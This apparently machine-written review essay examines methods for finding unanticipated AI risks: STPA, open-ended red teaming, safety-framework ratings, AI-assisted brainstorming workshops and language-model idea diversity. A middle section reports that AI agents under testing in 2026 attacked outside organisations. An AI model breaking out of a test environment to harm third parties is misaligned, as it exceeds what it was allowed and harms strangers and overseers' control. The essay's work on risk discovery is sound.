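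Mylius concludes that STPA identified new causes and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case. This is Mylius's own judgement, and no independent panel compared the two analyses, blind or otherwise. Benjamin Hilton, who supervised the project, also co-wrote the earlier sketch, which gives some reassurance that Mylius understood it correctly. Mylius also acknowledges that the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and that another systematic method might find the same causes.

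The study therefore shows that STPA can identify specific, plausible ways for an AI safety system to fail, but not that it finds more of them than other methods would in the same time. To find out, researchers could repeat the torpedo experiment and include STPA and separate written lists among the methods compared.

Mylius proposes a simpler trial inside an AI company. One or two people would analyse a real system, compare the results with the company's existing list of risks, and record the cost of the analysis and the severity of any new risks. Someone who works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. The results would be more convincing if the analysts didn't see the existing list until they had finished their analysis.

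Some evidence comes from a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months using STPA to study the reliability of the company's services. If Google had known from the start about the defects they found, it could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is closer to later importance, the third measure of new ideas, because the incidents happened. But hindsight may have helped the engineers decide which defects to look for, unless they did their analysis without knowing about the incidents.

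Companies might also object that STPA is subjective, slow and heavy on paperwork. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be the best evidence available when an event has never happened before, and that companies can start with the losses that worry them most. Starting there saves time, but it directs the search towards dangers the company already has in mind.

### Why a systematic search can still miss things

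STPA is one of many established techniques. In 2023 Koessler and Schuett reviewed popular ways of assessing risk in other safety-critical industries for companies that want to build very advanced AI, and Mylius cites their review as one of the works that made the case for using STPA. Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that an analysis has missed no significant risk. That seems right, but a systematic method doesn't justify that confidence by itself, because a team can answer all four questions about every instruction in its diagram even if the diagram or the list of losses is incomplete.

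The research-agent example has gaps of this kind. Mylius took the hazards from a threat model that the example assumes already exists, and placed the internet outside the system boundary. All six losses fall on the AI company: intellectual property, productivity, reputation, money, legal compliance and the ability to operate. These limits are sensible for a demonstration, and Mylius notes that a full analysis might include losses to others, such as damage to national security.

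In summer 2026, AI agents at two companies attacked other organisations, whose losses aren't among the six on the list. An analyst using that list might still have considered such an attack, because it could damage the company's reputation or break the law. But the analyst would have had no direct reason to ask which other organisations might be harmed or how they could protect themselves.

So STPA still needs another method for making the first lists. A company could ask its staff and some outsiders to write down, separately, everyone who might lose something if the system failed, and then start from the combined list. This might be a better use of a premortem than asking a team to predict every technical fault, since STPA already has a procedure for finding those.

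Nobody can prove that a hazard analysis is complete, because any list they could check it against may be incomplete too. A method that finds every cause of past accidents could still miss the cause of a future one.

### Red teaming without a list

Red teaming means attacking or probing a system to find its weaknesses. Some red teams check a given list. For example, testers might send a model 300 dangerous requests and count how many it fulfils. The test is easy to repeat after an update, and its results are easy to compare between models. But if the model fulfils 2% of the requests, testers learn nothing from that about dangers the 300 requests don't cover.

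In open-ended red teaming, testers look for whatever could go wrong. A tester working from a list might try to make the ordering system reveal confidential prices or approve a fraudulent invoice. In an open-ended test, the same person might connect it to a copy of the supplier's system, let the two trade over a weekend, and find that this had produced 40,000 orders.

People use the term "red teaming" for both activities, so a company that says it red-teamed a model may not have looked for unlisted risks. The Code lists red teaming as one of several possible evaluation methods and open-ended testing as a separate requirement. METR (2025), a group that tests AI models, published a template for company safety policies based on the Code. The template also includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours and properties.

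Open-ended testing is easy to do badly. A company could give three testers an afternoon, find nothing and submit a true but almost worthless report that it had met the requirement. Martino Lena makes the broader criticism that companies decide what counts as conclusive evidence and when to stop testing, which affects how safe a model appears, but don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would leave companies free to make them but let the AI Office see what they had chosen.

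There is a standard way to make the decision to stop less arbitrary. Ecologists use it to judge whether further surveys of a forest are likely to find new species. Suppose testers run n sessions, and f₁ is the number of types of unexpected behaviour that they have seen in exactly one session. Then

expected number of new types in the next session ≈ f₁ / n

If 15 types have appeared only once in 500 sessions, the estimated rate of new types is 15/500 = 0.03 per session, or about one every 33 sessions, which is a strong reason to continue. If the testers run another 500 sessions and only five types have appeared exactly once across all 1,000, the estimate falls to 5/1,000 = 0.005, or one every 200 sessions.

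The formula assumes that the next session will be like the earlier ones, so a low estimate from a team of chemists is weak evidence of what an accountant would find. It also counts a trivial oddity and a catastrophic fault equally, and it ignores behaviour that appears only after a model has been running for weeks. A company could still report the estimate alongside the number of sessions, the testers' backgrounds and the instructions they received, which would make it much easier to recognise an afternoon of testing done for show.

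### When the test causes the harm

In the breaches at Hugging Face and the other organisations, testing exposed a serious problem by causing it. The Code already names loss of control and cyberattacks as risks, and it lists "access to tools" as a source of risk. The route to harm stands out, though, because the models attacked organisations outside the test while being tested.

A list of broad categories can therefore look complete while leaving out an important route to harm. A safety team that reads "cyber offence" would normally think of criminals using the finished product, so it might plan safeguards for the release and pay less attention to the weeks before it. If the team realised that the test itself could harm a stranger, it would take different precautions, such as putting stronger barriers around the test and planning how to warn other organisations if a model gets out.

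Public information doesn't show whether either company had considered this route. One of them might have listed it and judged it too unlikely, and better brainstorming would then help only if it changed that estimate. It wouldn't help if the company had prepared for the route with barriers that failed. The Commission has asked how the companies have changed their risk assessments, and the answers could help to settle this if the Commission publishes them.

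Under the Code, each signatory has to take account of incidents involving similar models when it compiles its own list of risks, so a risk that surprises one company should then be known to the others. This works well for companies that face the risk later, but the first company still has to find it some other way.

### What companies promise in writing

Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

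The table compares the median company with a hypothetical one that matched the best existing score on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Risk identification had the lowest median score of the four areas. Most companies scored close to zero on the part that covers finding unknown risks, mainly through open-ended red teaming. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and don't define a process for detecting new threats. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every risk identification criterion would still get less than half of the available points.

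The scores measure what companies have promised in these documents, which may differ from what they do. A company might run excellent open-ended tests and never mention them in its framework. Mylius notes that some frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but don't describe a systematic method. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether companies made commitments, not how good those commitments were, so a company that promises a poor exercise could score higher than one that runs a good exercise without writing it down.

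The choice of standard also affects the results. The criteria follow a risk management framework published earlier in 2025, and three people who wrote it also worked on the ratings. Another group might give less weight to practices from nuclear power, where the technology changes slowly, and more to how quickly a company responds to surprises. But a different weighting would barely raise the scores on unknown risks, because a company that scores close to zero has promised almost nothing that a rater could credit.

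Companies have a reason to keep their promises vague. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company that promises 1,000 hours of open-ended testing before every release could break that promise by stopping at 900, so promising only to "consider" such testing is much safer legally, though the company may then do less to find new risks. Stelling and colleagues found a lot of such language, including in commitments to pause development, and some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

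The European Code could partly counteract this incentive, because it requires signatories with the most advanced models to do open-ended testing, whatever they promise the public. These companies must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. The ratings date from before enforcement began, so companies may have improved their searches since. If companies report the details only to the regulator, outside raters could keep giving low scores to those that now search much harder.

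## Workshops in which teams brainstormed AI harms with and without AI

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) compared teams that brainstormed with and without a language model. The teams carried out an impact assessment, which means listing an AI system's possible benefits and risks and then proposing ways to reduce the risks. The researchers had reviewed eight earlier studies of AI tools for this kind of work and found that all the tools were meant for individuals.

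### The Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping

The researchers started with 30 structured methods and chose two that commercial risk-assessment software already uses.

In the Futures Wheel, a team writes a trend in the middle of the page, such as "Chatbot companions will become mainstream", and asks what would happen next. The answers form a ring around the trend. The team then asks the same question about those answers to make a second ring, and again to make a third. In an invented example, lonely people talk to a chatbot every evening (first ring), so they stop going to their local clubs (second ring), and the clubs close (third ring), which also hurts members who have never used a chatbot.

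An idea goes on the wheel only if everyone on the team finds it plausible. This rule keeps out nonsense, but it could also keep out an idea that only one person understands, such as the runaway loop of orders. If each of four colleagues has a 70% chance of finding the loop plausible, and they judge independently, it has a 24% chance of getting onto the wheel.

In Empathy Mapping, a team considers the AI system from the point of view of one person it affects. The team fills in six headings about that person, as in this invented example.

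| Heading | A widower of 74 who uses a chatbot companion |
|---|---|
| Sees | Adverts for a friend who always has time |
| Says | "It's only a bit of company" |
| Does | Talks to it until two in the morning |
| Hears | His daughter's warnings about online scams |
| Thinks | She would make me stop if she knew |
| Feels | Less lonely, and slightly ashamed |

A team could use this map to spot the risk that the man would tell nobody if a fraudster imitated his chatbot. Each team mapped two people, one they found easy to identify with and one they didn't.

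The control method was free-form brainstorming on a blank page. Whichever method they used, teams then marked their entries as good, bad or neutral, grouped them, added related benefits and risks, and proposed mitigations.

### From interruptions to hints

The AI tool was a sidebar in Miro, an online whiteboard, and ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Govers and colleagues designed it in the summer of 2025 with the help of 28 people in five workshops.

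In the first two workshops, teams worked without AI and then said what help they would have liked. Some wanted the AI to contribute ideas as an extra team member, so the researchers built a version that posted an idea every five to seven minutes. The teams in the other three workshops found this intrusive, and one person called it "patronising". Conversation stopped while everyone read the long messages, a new form of production blocking.

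The final version offered ideas only when the team asked for them and kept them to about ten words. It could also group the team's notes, look up real incidents involving similar AI systems, or give a hint of three to five words about an area the team hadn't covered.

A hint works much like the category names that helped people list more objectives in Bond and colleagues' experiments, because it gives people an area to consider but leaves them to come up with the ideas themselves. But the instructions for the hint button gave GPT-4.1 ten areas to focus on, including privacy breaches, malicious hackers, algorithmic bias and environmental impacts, so the button was more likely to remind a team of a familiar category than to suggest one that standard lists leave out.

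### More ideas, but not many more risks

Ten further workshops, with 54 people in total, tested the final tool. Six teams considered a chatbot companion for emotional support, with one AI-assisted team and one unassisted team for each of the three methods. The other four teams used only the two structured methods and considered a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants. Each workshop lasted an hour and 45 minutes. Teams imagined that they worked for the company developing the system and looked for risks that its developers could realistically address.

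| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| People | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Govers and colleagues report that the AI-assisted teams produced 48% more impacts for the chatbot, which matches these counts. For the kidney system they report 22% more, but the counts are 138 with AI and 98 without, a 41% increase. The 22% is probably a mistake, since it is the increase in benefits alone, from 27 to 33. Their separate breakdown by method also totals 236 impacts for the kidney system, as the table does.

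The AI-assisted teams also had more members. Per person, they produced 39% more impacts for the chatbot and 11% more for the kidney system. These figures may slightly understate the AI's effect, because each person tends to produce less in a larger group.

Most of the extra impacts were benefits and mitigations. Only 16 of the 79 extra impacts for the chatbot were risks, as were only four of the 40 for the kidney system. The AI-assisted kidney teams listed fewer risks per person than the unassisted ones (3.3 versus 3.8). The tool may be good at helping a team work out what to do about a danger, but these counts are weak evidence that it helps people find dangers.

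### What the ratings measured

The researchers recruited 90 people online who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. Each impact received ratings from five of them. The table shows the average ratings for risks.

| Rating | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
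| Probability (1–7) | 4.83 | 4.40 | 4.88 | 4.99 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Uniqueness (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, the AI-assisted teams' risks scored significantly higher on plausibility, probability and severity, but not on uniqueness or novelty. For the kidney system, only the difference in uniqueness was significant.

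"Uniqueness" is a misleading name, because raters judged whether a risk was specific to this use of AI, not whether other people had thought of it. "The system gives a kidney to the wrong patient" is very specific to a transplant system, but it is also obvious. For novelty, raters placed each risk on a scale from mundane to imaginative. This is closer to what a search for missing considerations needs, but it doesn't establish whether a risk is already on the company's list.

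High scores for plausibility and probability can count against a method meant to find surprises, because familiar risks are the easiest to believe. The Futures Wheel results suggest that this is a real problem. Across the chatbot workshops, the average plausibility of risks fell from 3.69 in the first ring to 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third, but raters did not find the more distant consequences more novel.

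The difference in uniqueness for the kidney system could also be due to chance. The researchers compared six ratings each for benefits, risks and mitigations, a total of 18 comparisons for that system. Three were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. One of the three favored the unassisted teams, whose benefits were more specific to the system than the assisted teams' (2.09 against 1.90).

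Govers and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. Most people are familiar with chatbots, so a team can judge the tool's suggestions about them and build on those suggestions, which is harder with transplants. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Nobody in the AI-assisted kidney teams worked in or studied health or life sciences, and the researchers didn't recruit raters for medical knowledge. A team of transplant surgeons might have benefited much more from the tool, or might have learned nothing new from it.

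### What the people and the AI each contributed

The researchers noticed that the risks people suggested were more systemic and longer-term, while those the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could do or get wrong. If this is right, a team that relied mostly on the tool would tend to miss slow changes in society, such as the closure of the clubs.

This was an impression from reading the results, and the researchers give no counts. The instructions to GPT-4.1 could also explain much of the pattern. They called for a specific, actionable risk in under ten words, written as a verb and an object, such as "Amplifies discrimination in hiring decisions". The AI system is the unstated subject of such a phrase, so the format favours things the system does over things that happen around it. Different instructions might lead the same model to list more systemic risks.

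Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Govers and colleagues see this as a sign that teams used the tool selectively and continued to think for themselves. But the tool may have done little to stimulate people's own thinking. If the share was just under a quarter for the chatbot, the assisted teams thought of about 182 of their 242 impacts themselves, or 12.1 per person, compared with 11.6 in the unassisted teams. Nearly all of the per-person increase would then be the AI's own suggestions. If the share was much lower, the tool did more to prompt people's ideas.

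Teams mostly used the AI when they had run out of ideas or were short of time. Several people said they wanted to think of their own ideas first, which is sensible because examples can narrow a search. But the end of a session is a worse time to ask for help. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". A company could avoid this by scheduling AI use for halfway through the session and keeping the last half hour for checking its suggestions.

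After the chatbot workshops, members of AI-assisted teams were less anxious than members of unassisted teams (1.77 against 2.47 on a five-point scale) and more confident about assessing risks (3.80 against 3.03). They were also more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend or relative, even though their teams had listed more risks. Some of this comfort may be justified, because their teams had also listed more mitigations. But nobody had built or tested those mitigations, so the comfort could equally be false security from having a long list.

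### One team for each combination

The experiment's biggest weakness is that only one team tried each combination of method, system and AI assistance. If one team included an unusually inventive person, there is no way to separate that person's effect from the tool's. Small differences in the ratings can look statistically reliable because the researchers collected hundreds of impacts, each with five raters, but all those impacts came from ten teams.

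In five pairs, the teams differed only in whether they had the AI. If the tool made no difference, each assisted team would have about an even chance of beating its partner, so the assisted teams would win all three chatbot pairs about one time in eight and all five pairs about one time in 32. Even winning all five would therefore be fairly modest evidence that the tool helped. The published results combine the teams, so readers can't check how many pairs the assisted teams won.

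The researchers also formed the teams from strangers, recruited separately, to avoid the influence of existing relationships. This makes the teams easier to compare, but colleagues, unlike these strangers, know their product and have managers to worry about. A tool might help colleagues less, because they already know where the problems are, or more, because its output can include subjects nobody wants to mention.

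GPT-4.1 is well out of date. A current model would probably know far more about transplants, so the kidney system's weak results are weak evidence of how well today's tools would do. The findings about interruptions and time pressure may stay relevant longer, since they are mostly about people.

The workshops didn't include a group of people who each wrote a list alone, although working alone roughly doubled the number of ideas in Diehl and Stroebe's experiments. A company that wants more ideas might therefore gain more from having people work in separate rooms than from adding an AI to the meeting. The researchers also had no list of harms that really happened, like the one in the torpedo experiment, so they couldn't tell whether any team had found a risk that later mattered.

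### Earlier tools for individuals

Four earlier tools help one person at a time. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes the oldest, whose name is short for Anticipating Harms of AI. A user enters a planned use of AI, such as screening job applicants. GPT-3, an early language model, generates a list of groups that might be affected, and the program combines each group with 16 types of error. For each combination it writes a short scene, such as one in which you are an applicant and the system has wrongly judged you unqualified. Crowd workers and GPT-3 then complete the sentence "you may be harmed because".

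Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) runs inside the software people use to write prompts for new AI applications. It compares the user's prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and shows the most similar ones. A language model also builds a branching diagram that leads from possible uses to the people affected and then to harms, and the user can edit every branch.

*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 suggest uses of a technology, rather than harms, in 46 areas of life, then sort them into the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) searches for risks that people have already recorded. It draws on 649 real incidents and 2,672 distinct risk sections from model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models.

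The user studies of these tools measured quite different things.

| Tool | People in the study | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA! | 98 crowd workers, then nine specialists in responsible AI | Variety of harms, then the specialists' opinions | Crowd workers and GPT-3 together produced more types of harm than either alone |
| Farsight | 42 people recruited at Google | Number, likelihood and severity of harms | About four more harms per person than with a written guide, but no likelier or more severe |
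| ExploreGen | 25 AI developers and compliance specialists | Coverage of uses in research papers, then opinions | 72 of 75 known uses of facial recognition |
| RiskRAG | 50 developers, then 115 developers, designers and media professionals | Preference, then how people chose between two AI models | 74% of the 50 developers preferred it to an ordinary model card, and the second group chose more carefully |

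ExploreGen is the only one of the four with a coverage score based on a reference list. It scored an impressive 96%, but the list came from published papers, many of which GPT-4 may have read in training, and Herdel and colleagues were generous in deciding what counted as a match. The tool also suggested 16 uses that they couldn't find in about three million papers, such as checking the identities of asylum seekers and identifying illegal loggers. Herdel and colleagues think these uses had probably appeared in the news or on social media.

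In the AHA! study, crowd workers' answers about an AI system that checks employees' messages covered an average of 13.7 types of harm per affected group. GPT-3's answers covered 14.1, and the two sets combined covered 19.2. But the combined set had six answers per scene, while each source alone had three, and asking three more crowd workers would also have added some variety.

The interviews come closer to testing whether the tool finds considerations that people miss. The nine specialists first brainstormed on their own, then read AHA!'s list, and all nine pointed out sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the stress on human content moderators, despite knowing how hard the job is. Several also worried that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reading through them. That concern is fair, since five scenarios produced 4,113 answers.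 AHA! starts from an error by the AI system, so it would be unlikely to find the runaway loop, in which both systems work as intended.

Farsight's four extra harms per person include model suggestions that users chose to keep, so the increase is less surprising than it looks. The results from people working without help are more informative. After using Farsight, they listed an average of 2.4 more harms for a new application than they had for a similar one beforehand, while people who had used the written guide hardly changed. Farsight users also thought more about people who are affected by an application but don't use it. This suggests that such a tool can teach people how to look for harms as well as supply answers, though the researchers tested people only immediately afterwards.

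The finding that Farsight's harms were no more likely or severe is weak evidence in either direction. Seven people, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the harms. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ratings this noisy could easily miss a real difference in quality.

RiskRAG can only find risks that someone has recorded, but a risk that is well known in one place can be missing in another. Rao and colleagues found that 86% of model cards don't mention any risks. For a developer who has never thought about risks, a search of old incidents may reveal more that they had missed than a brainstorm would. How useful the incidents are depends on how well they match the project. Some Farsight users found its news reports irrelevant, while people in the 2025 workshops valued real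 cases of romance fraud involving chatbots.

### Incidents and complaints as a source of ideas

*RiskLens*, published in autumn 2026, is about applying lessons from past incidents to the evaluation of other AI systems. It groups Farsight with BLIP, a tool that collects undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles so that researchers can look beyond those they already know.

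*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) classifies AI harms using complaints in Reddit comments instead of incidents. People may complain about a problem long before journalists or regulators take an interest, so this method could reveal harms earlier than a news search. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the method probably misses people like the widower with the chatbot. The paper describes its method as a way to find concerns that deserve closer study, and leaves open whether users' worries are reliable early signs of real harm.

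Researchers could answer a similar question about the older tools by comparing their lists with the harms that occurred later. Crowd workers wrote some of AHA!'s harms in the summer of 2022, and people have since used AI widely in hiring, lending, content moderation and diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues could check how many of the harms recorded in incident databases since then were on AHA!'s list, and whether crowd workers or GPT-3 had suggested them. As in the test on old crises, they would first have to shorten the list, perhaps by asking specialists who hadn't seen the incidents to pick the 50 most important harms.

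## Language models as generators of risks

In the workshops, the AI supplied fewer than a quarter of the ideas, and only when a team asked for them. A company could instead have a language model generate all the ideas by asking it thousands of times what could go wrong with a system. This costs little, so the main questions are how many different risks the model produces and whether they include any that people had missed.

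### Sample, merge and rank

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. **Sample.** Someone puts the same question to the model many times, starting a new conversation each time. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers vary.
2. **Merge.** A person or a program groups the answers that describe the same risk.
3. **Rank.** A person or a program puts the remaining risks in order, and the company reads from the top.

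In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) used this procedure to generate research ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system Si and colleagues used looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which repeatedly pairs each idea with others that have a similar record.

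Unusual risks are most likely to be overlooked at the ranking step. If the program ranks risks by how often they came up, a risk that appeared once in 1,000 answers goes to the bottom of the list.

### When to stop sampling

To decide when to stop, the company can use the formula given earlier for open-ended red teaming. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose 1,000 samples, each naming one risk, contain 120 distinct risks, and 40 of those appeared exactly once. Then

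chance that the next sample is new ≈ 40 / 1,000 = 4%

This works because the next sample should be about as likely to contain a new risk as each of the 1,000 samples was to contain one missing from the other 999. That was true of 40 samples, so the chance is about 4%. Another 1,000 samples would probably add fewer than 40 risks, because new ones become rarer as the list grows.

The estimate covers only what this model would still produce in answer to this question, not which risks exist. If a model gave the same five risks over and over, none of them would appear only once, so the estimate would be zero even if the five left out nearly everything important.

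The estimate also depends on how strictly the reviewer merges similar risks. A stricter reviewer who decided that 20 of the 40 rare risks were variations on common ones would get an estimate of 2% from the same answers. The 40 rare risks are worth reading whatever their rank, because they are the most likely to include an unfamiliar idea. Reading all 120 risks would take one person an hour or two.

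### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the largest study of repetition, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. A program then turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

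When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add less variety than expected.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too easy a comparison. Two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. Using the original answers, they found that pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with about 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request.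 So the models do repeat themselves, but a high similarity score is weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers than the models. Time as a river is one of the oldest metaphors, so people might overuse it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to collect human answers but didn't use the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

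For a list of risks, counting the different ideas is more useful than measuring how similar the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what time was compared to in 750 new answers from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. There were 37 different comparisons, but 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. This tentatively suggests asking a model for a long list rather than its single best answer, but most of the answers with several metaphors came from five of the models, which may differ from the others in other ways. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested.

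If a company asks for lists, it should apply the Good–Turing formula with care, because the items in one list depend on each other. A model that has just written "data theft" usually won't write it again, so counting each item as an independent sample would make the model look more inventive than it is.

### Personas, rewording and mixed models

A simple remedy is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on all 15 models and 12 topics. In one, they asked the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider which metaphor most language models would produce and then choose a different approach. This is much like the instruction in the Oklahoma experiments to find a place that fits the clues "for another reason."

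When a language model sorted the answers by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet persona and to 3.97 with the instruction to avoid the usual metaphor. (An effective number of four means as much variety as four equally common ideas.) Neither increase was statistically significant. By another measure, the poet persona made the answers nearly three times as varied, but that measure also counts differences in vocabulary and sentence structure.

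The most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify did fall, from 48% to about 35%. However, the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, so the true change in the number of ideas could be larger or smaller. A company that tries personas such as "a fraudster" or "a hospital manager" should count the distinct risks before and after, because a list can read very differently and still contain the same risks.

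Mixing models may help a little. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed a test in which Jiang's team pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models to one question, picked out the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The count would be one if every model had a separate set of answers, and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. It was about eight, so the models are not interchangeable by this measure, but nobody knows what 25 human writers would score.

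### 241 models and one probability

Models also give very similar estimates of how dangerous AI is. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models in November 2026 for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The question used the wording of an earlier survey of AI researchers.

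| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

Part of the difference arises because each model's figure is an average of five answers, while each researcher gave only one. But the published reliability figures imply that single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about six points, only a quarter of the researchers'. Models released since March 2026 agree even more closely than older ones.

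This is strong evidence that the models give similar probabilities, but it doesn't show whether they would list similar risks. Kauk also asked for the most likely cause, and 88% of answers were loss of control over AI. The models had to choose from four causes in the prompt, so the question could not show whether any model would have generated a fifth.

The result matters more for ranking risks. Malicious use received almost no votes, and organisational failures received 1%. If a company asked ten models to vote on which catastrophic risk to investigate first, it might get ten votes for the same risk and mistake them for independent support. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys of experts. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

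### Research ideas before and after a trial

Research ideas are the best-studied kind of idea that language models generate. In a 2024 experiment, Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the researchers' but slightly less feasible.

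An idea that doesn't work can seem novel to reviewers simply because nobody has pursued it. In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts carried out randomly assigned ideas, and other researchers reviewed the finished projects. The table shows how the average scores changed, as reported in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*.

| Change in score after the trial | AI's ideas | Experts' ideas |
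|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the trial, the AI's ideas led on effectiveness by 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they trailed by 4.13 to 4.78, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. The models are now at least two years old, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting lesson is that a risk that impresses readers as original may prove unfounded when an engineer examines it. A company can often check this with little effort, for example through a weekend trial like the one described earlier for the two ordering systems.

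Using a language model as the judge may make matters worse. In *HindSight*, Bo Jiang (2026) gave an idea generator only the literature from before a cut-off date and compared its ideas with papers published over the next 30 months. An idea scored well if it matched a paper that later attracted citations or appeared at a leading venue. Ideas that a language model rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). This measure is biased against unusual ideas, since an idea that nobody pursued within 30 months scores nothing, however good it is. Even so, a company can't assume that the risks a model ranks as most original are the most worth reading.

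Models may also undervalue novelty when they review. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work showing that language models' reviews of papers focus on technical validity and address novelty less than experts' reviews do. A model that reviews this way might approve a well-described version of data theft and reject a sketchy account of the loop.

### How good current models are at research

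Current models are much better researchers than those of 2024. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model or expert chose which experiments to run and drew the conclusions, while the same AI programmer wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, so it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37 times), but even the lower figure is above human level. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

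Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The researchers supplied every problem in TasteVal, so it leaves out problem choice, the part of research taste closest to raising a missing consideration.

They also looked for new ideas in the models' submissions. A language model sorted 540 final submissions into four classes, according to whether they followed a known recipe, combined known parts, changed the structure of a part, or contained a part that didn't exist in the literature. None fell into the last class, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' submissions didn't contain an invented part either. The tasks may not have needed one, so this result doesn't show that people are more inventive than models.

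In a further experiment, the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had no clear measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also disadvantaged the models, because the experts had known how their work would be scored. Both models built their own tests in nearly every attempt, which is some evidence that they can cope without knowing the scoring method.

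Other results from autumn 2026 are less favorable. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a recent paper and proposed small follow-up experiments. Most of the proposals were sound, but few opened a new direction. Most tested the paper itself or extended it in a way that many researchers would think of.

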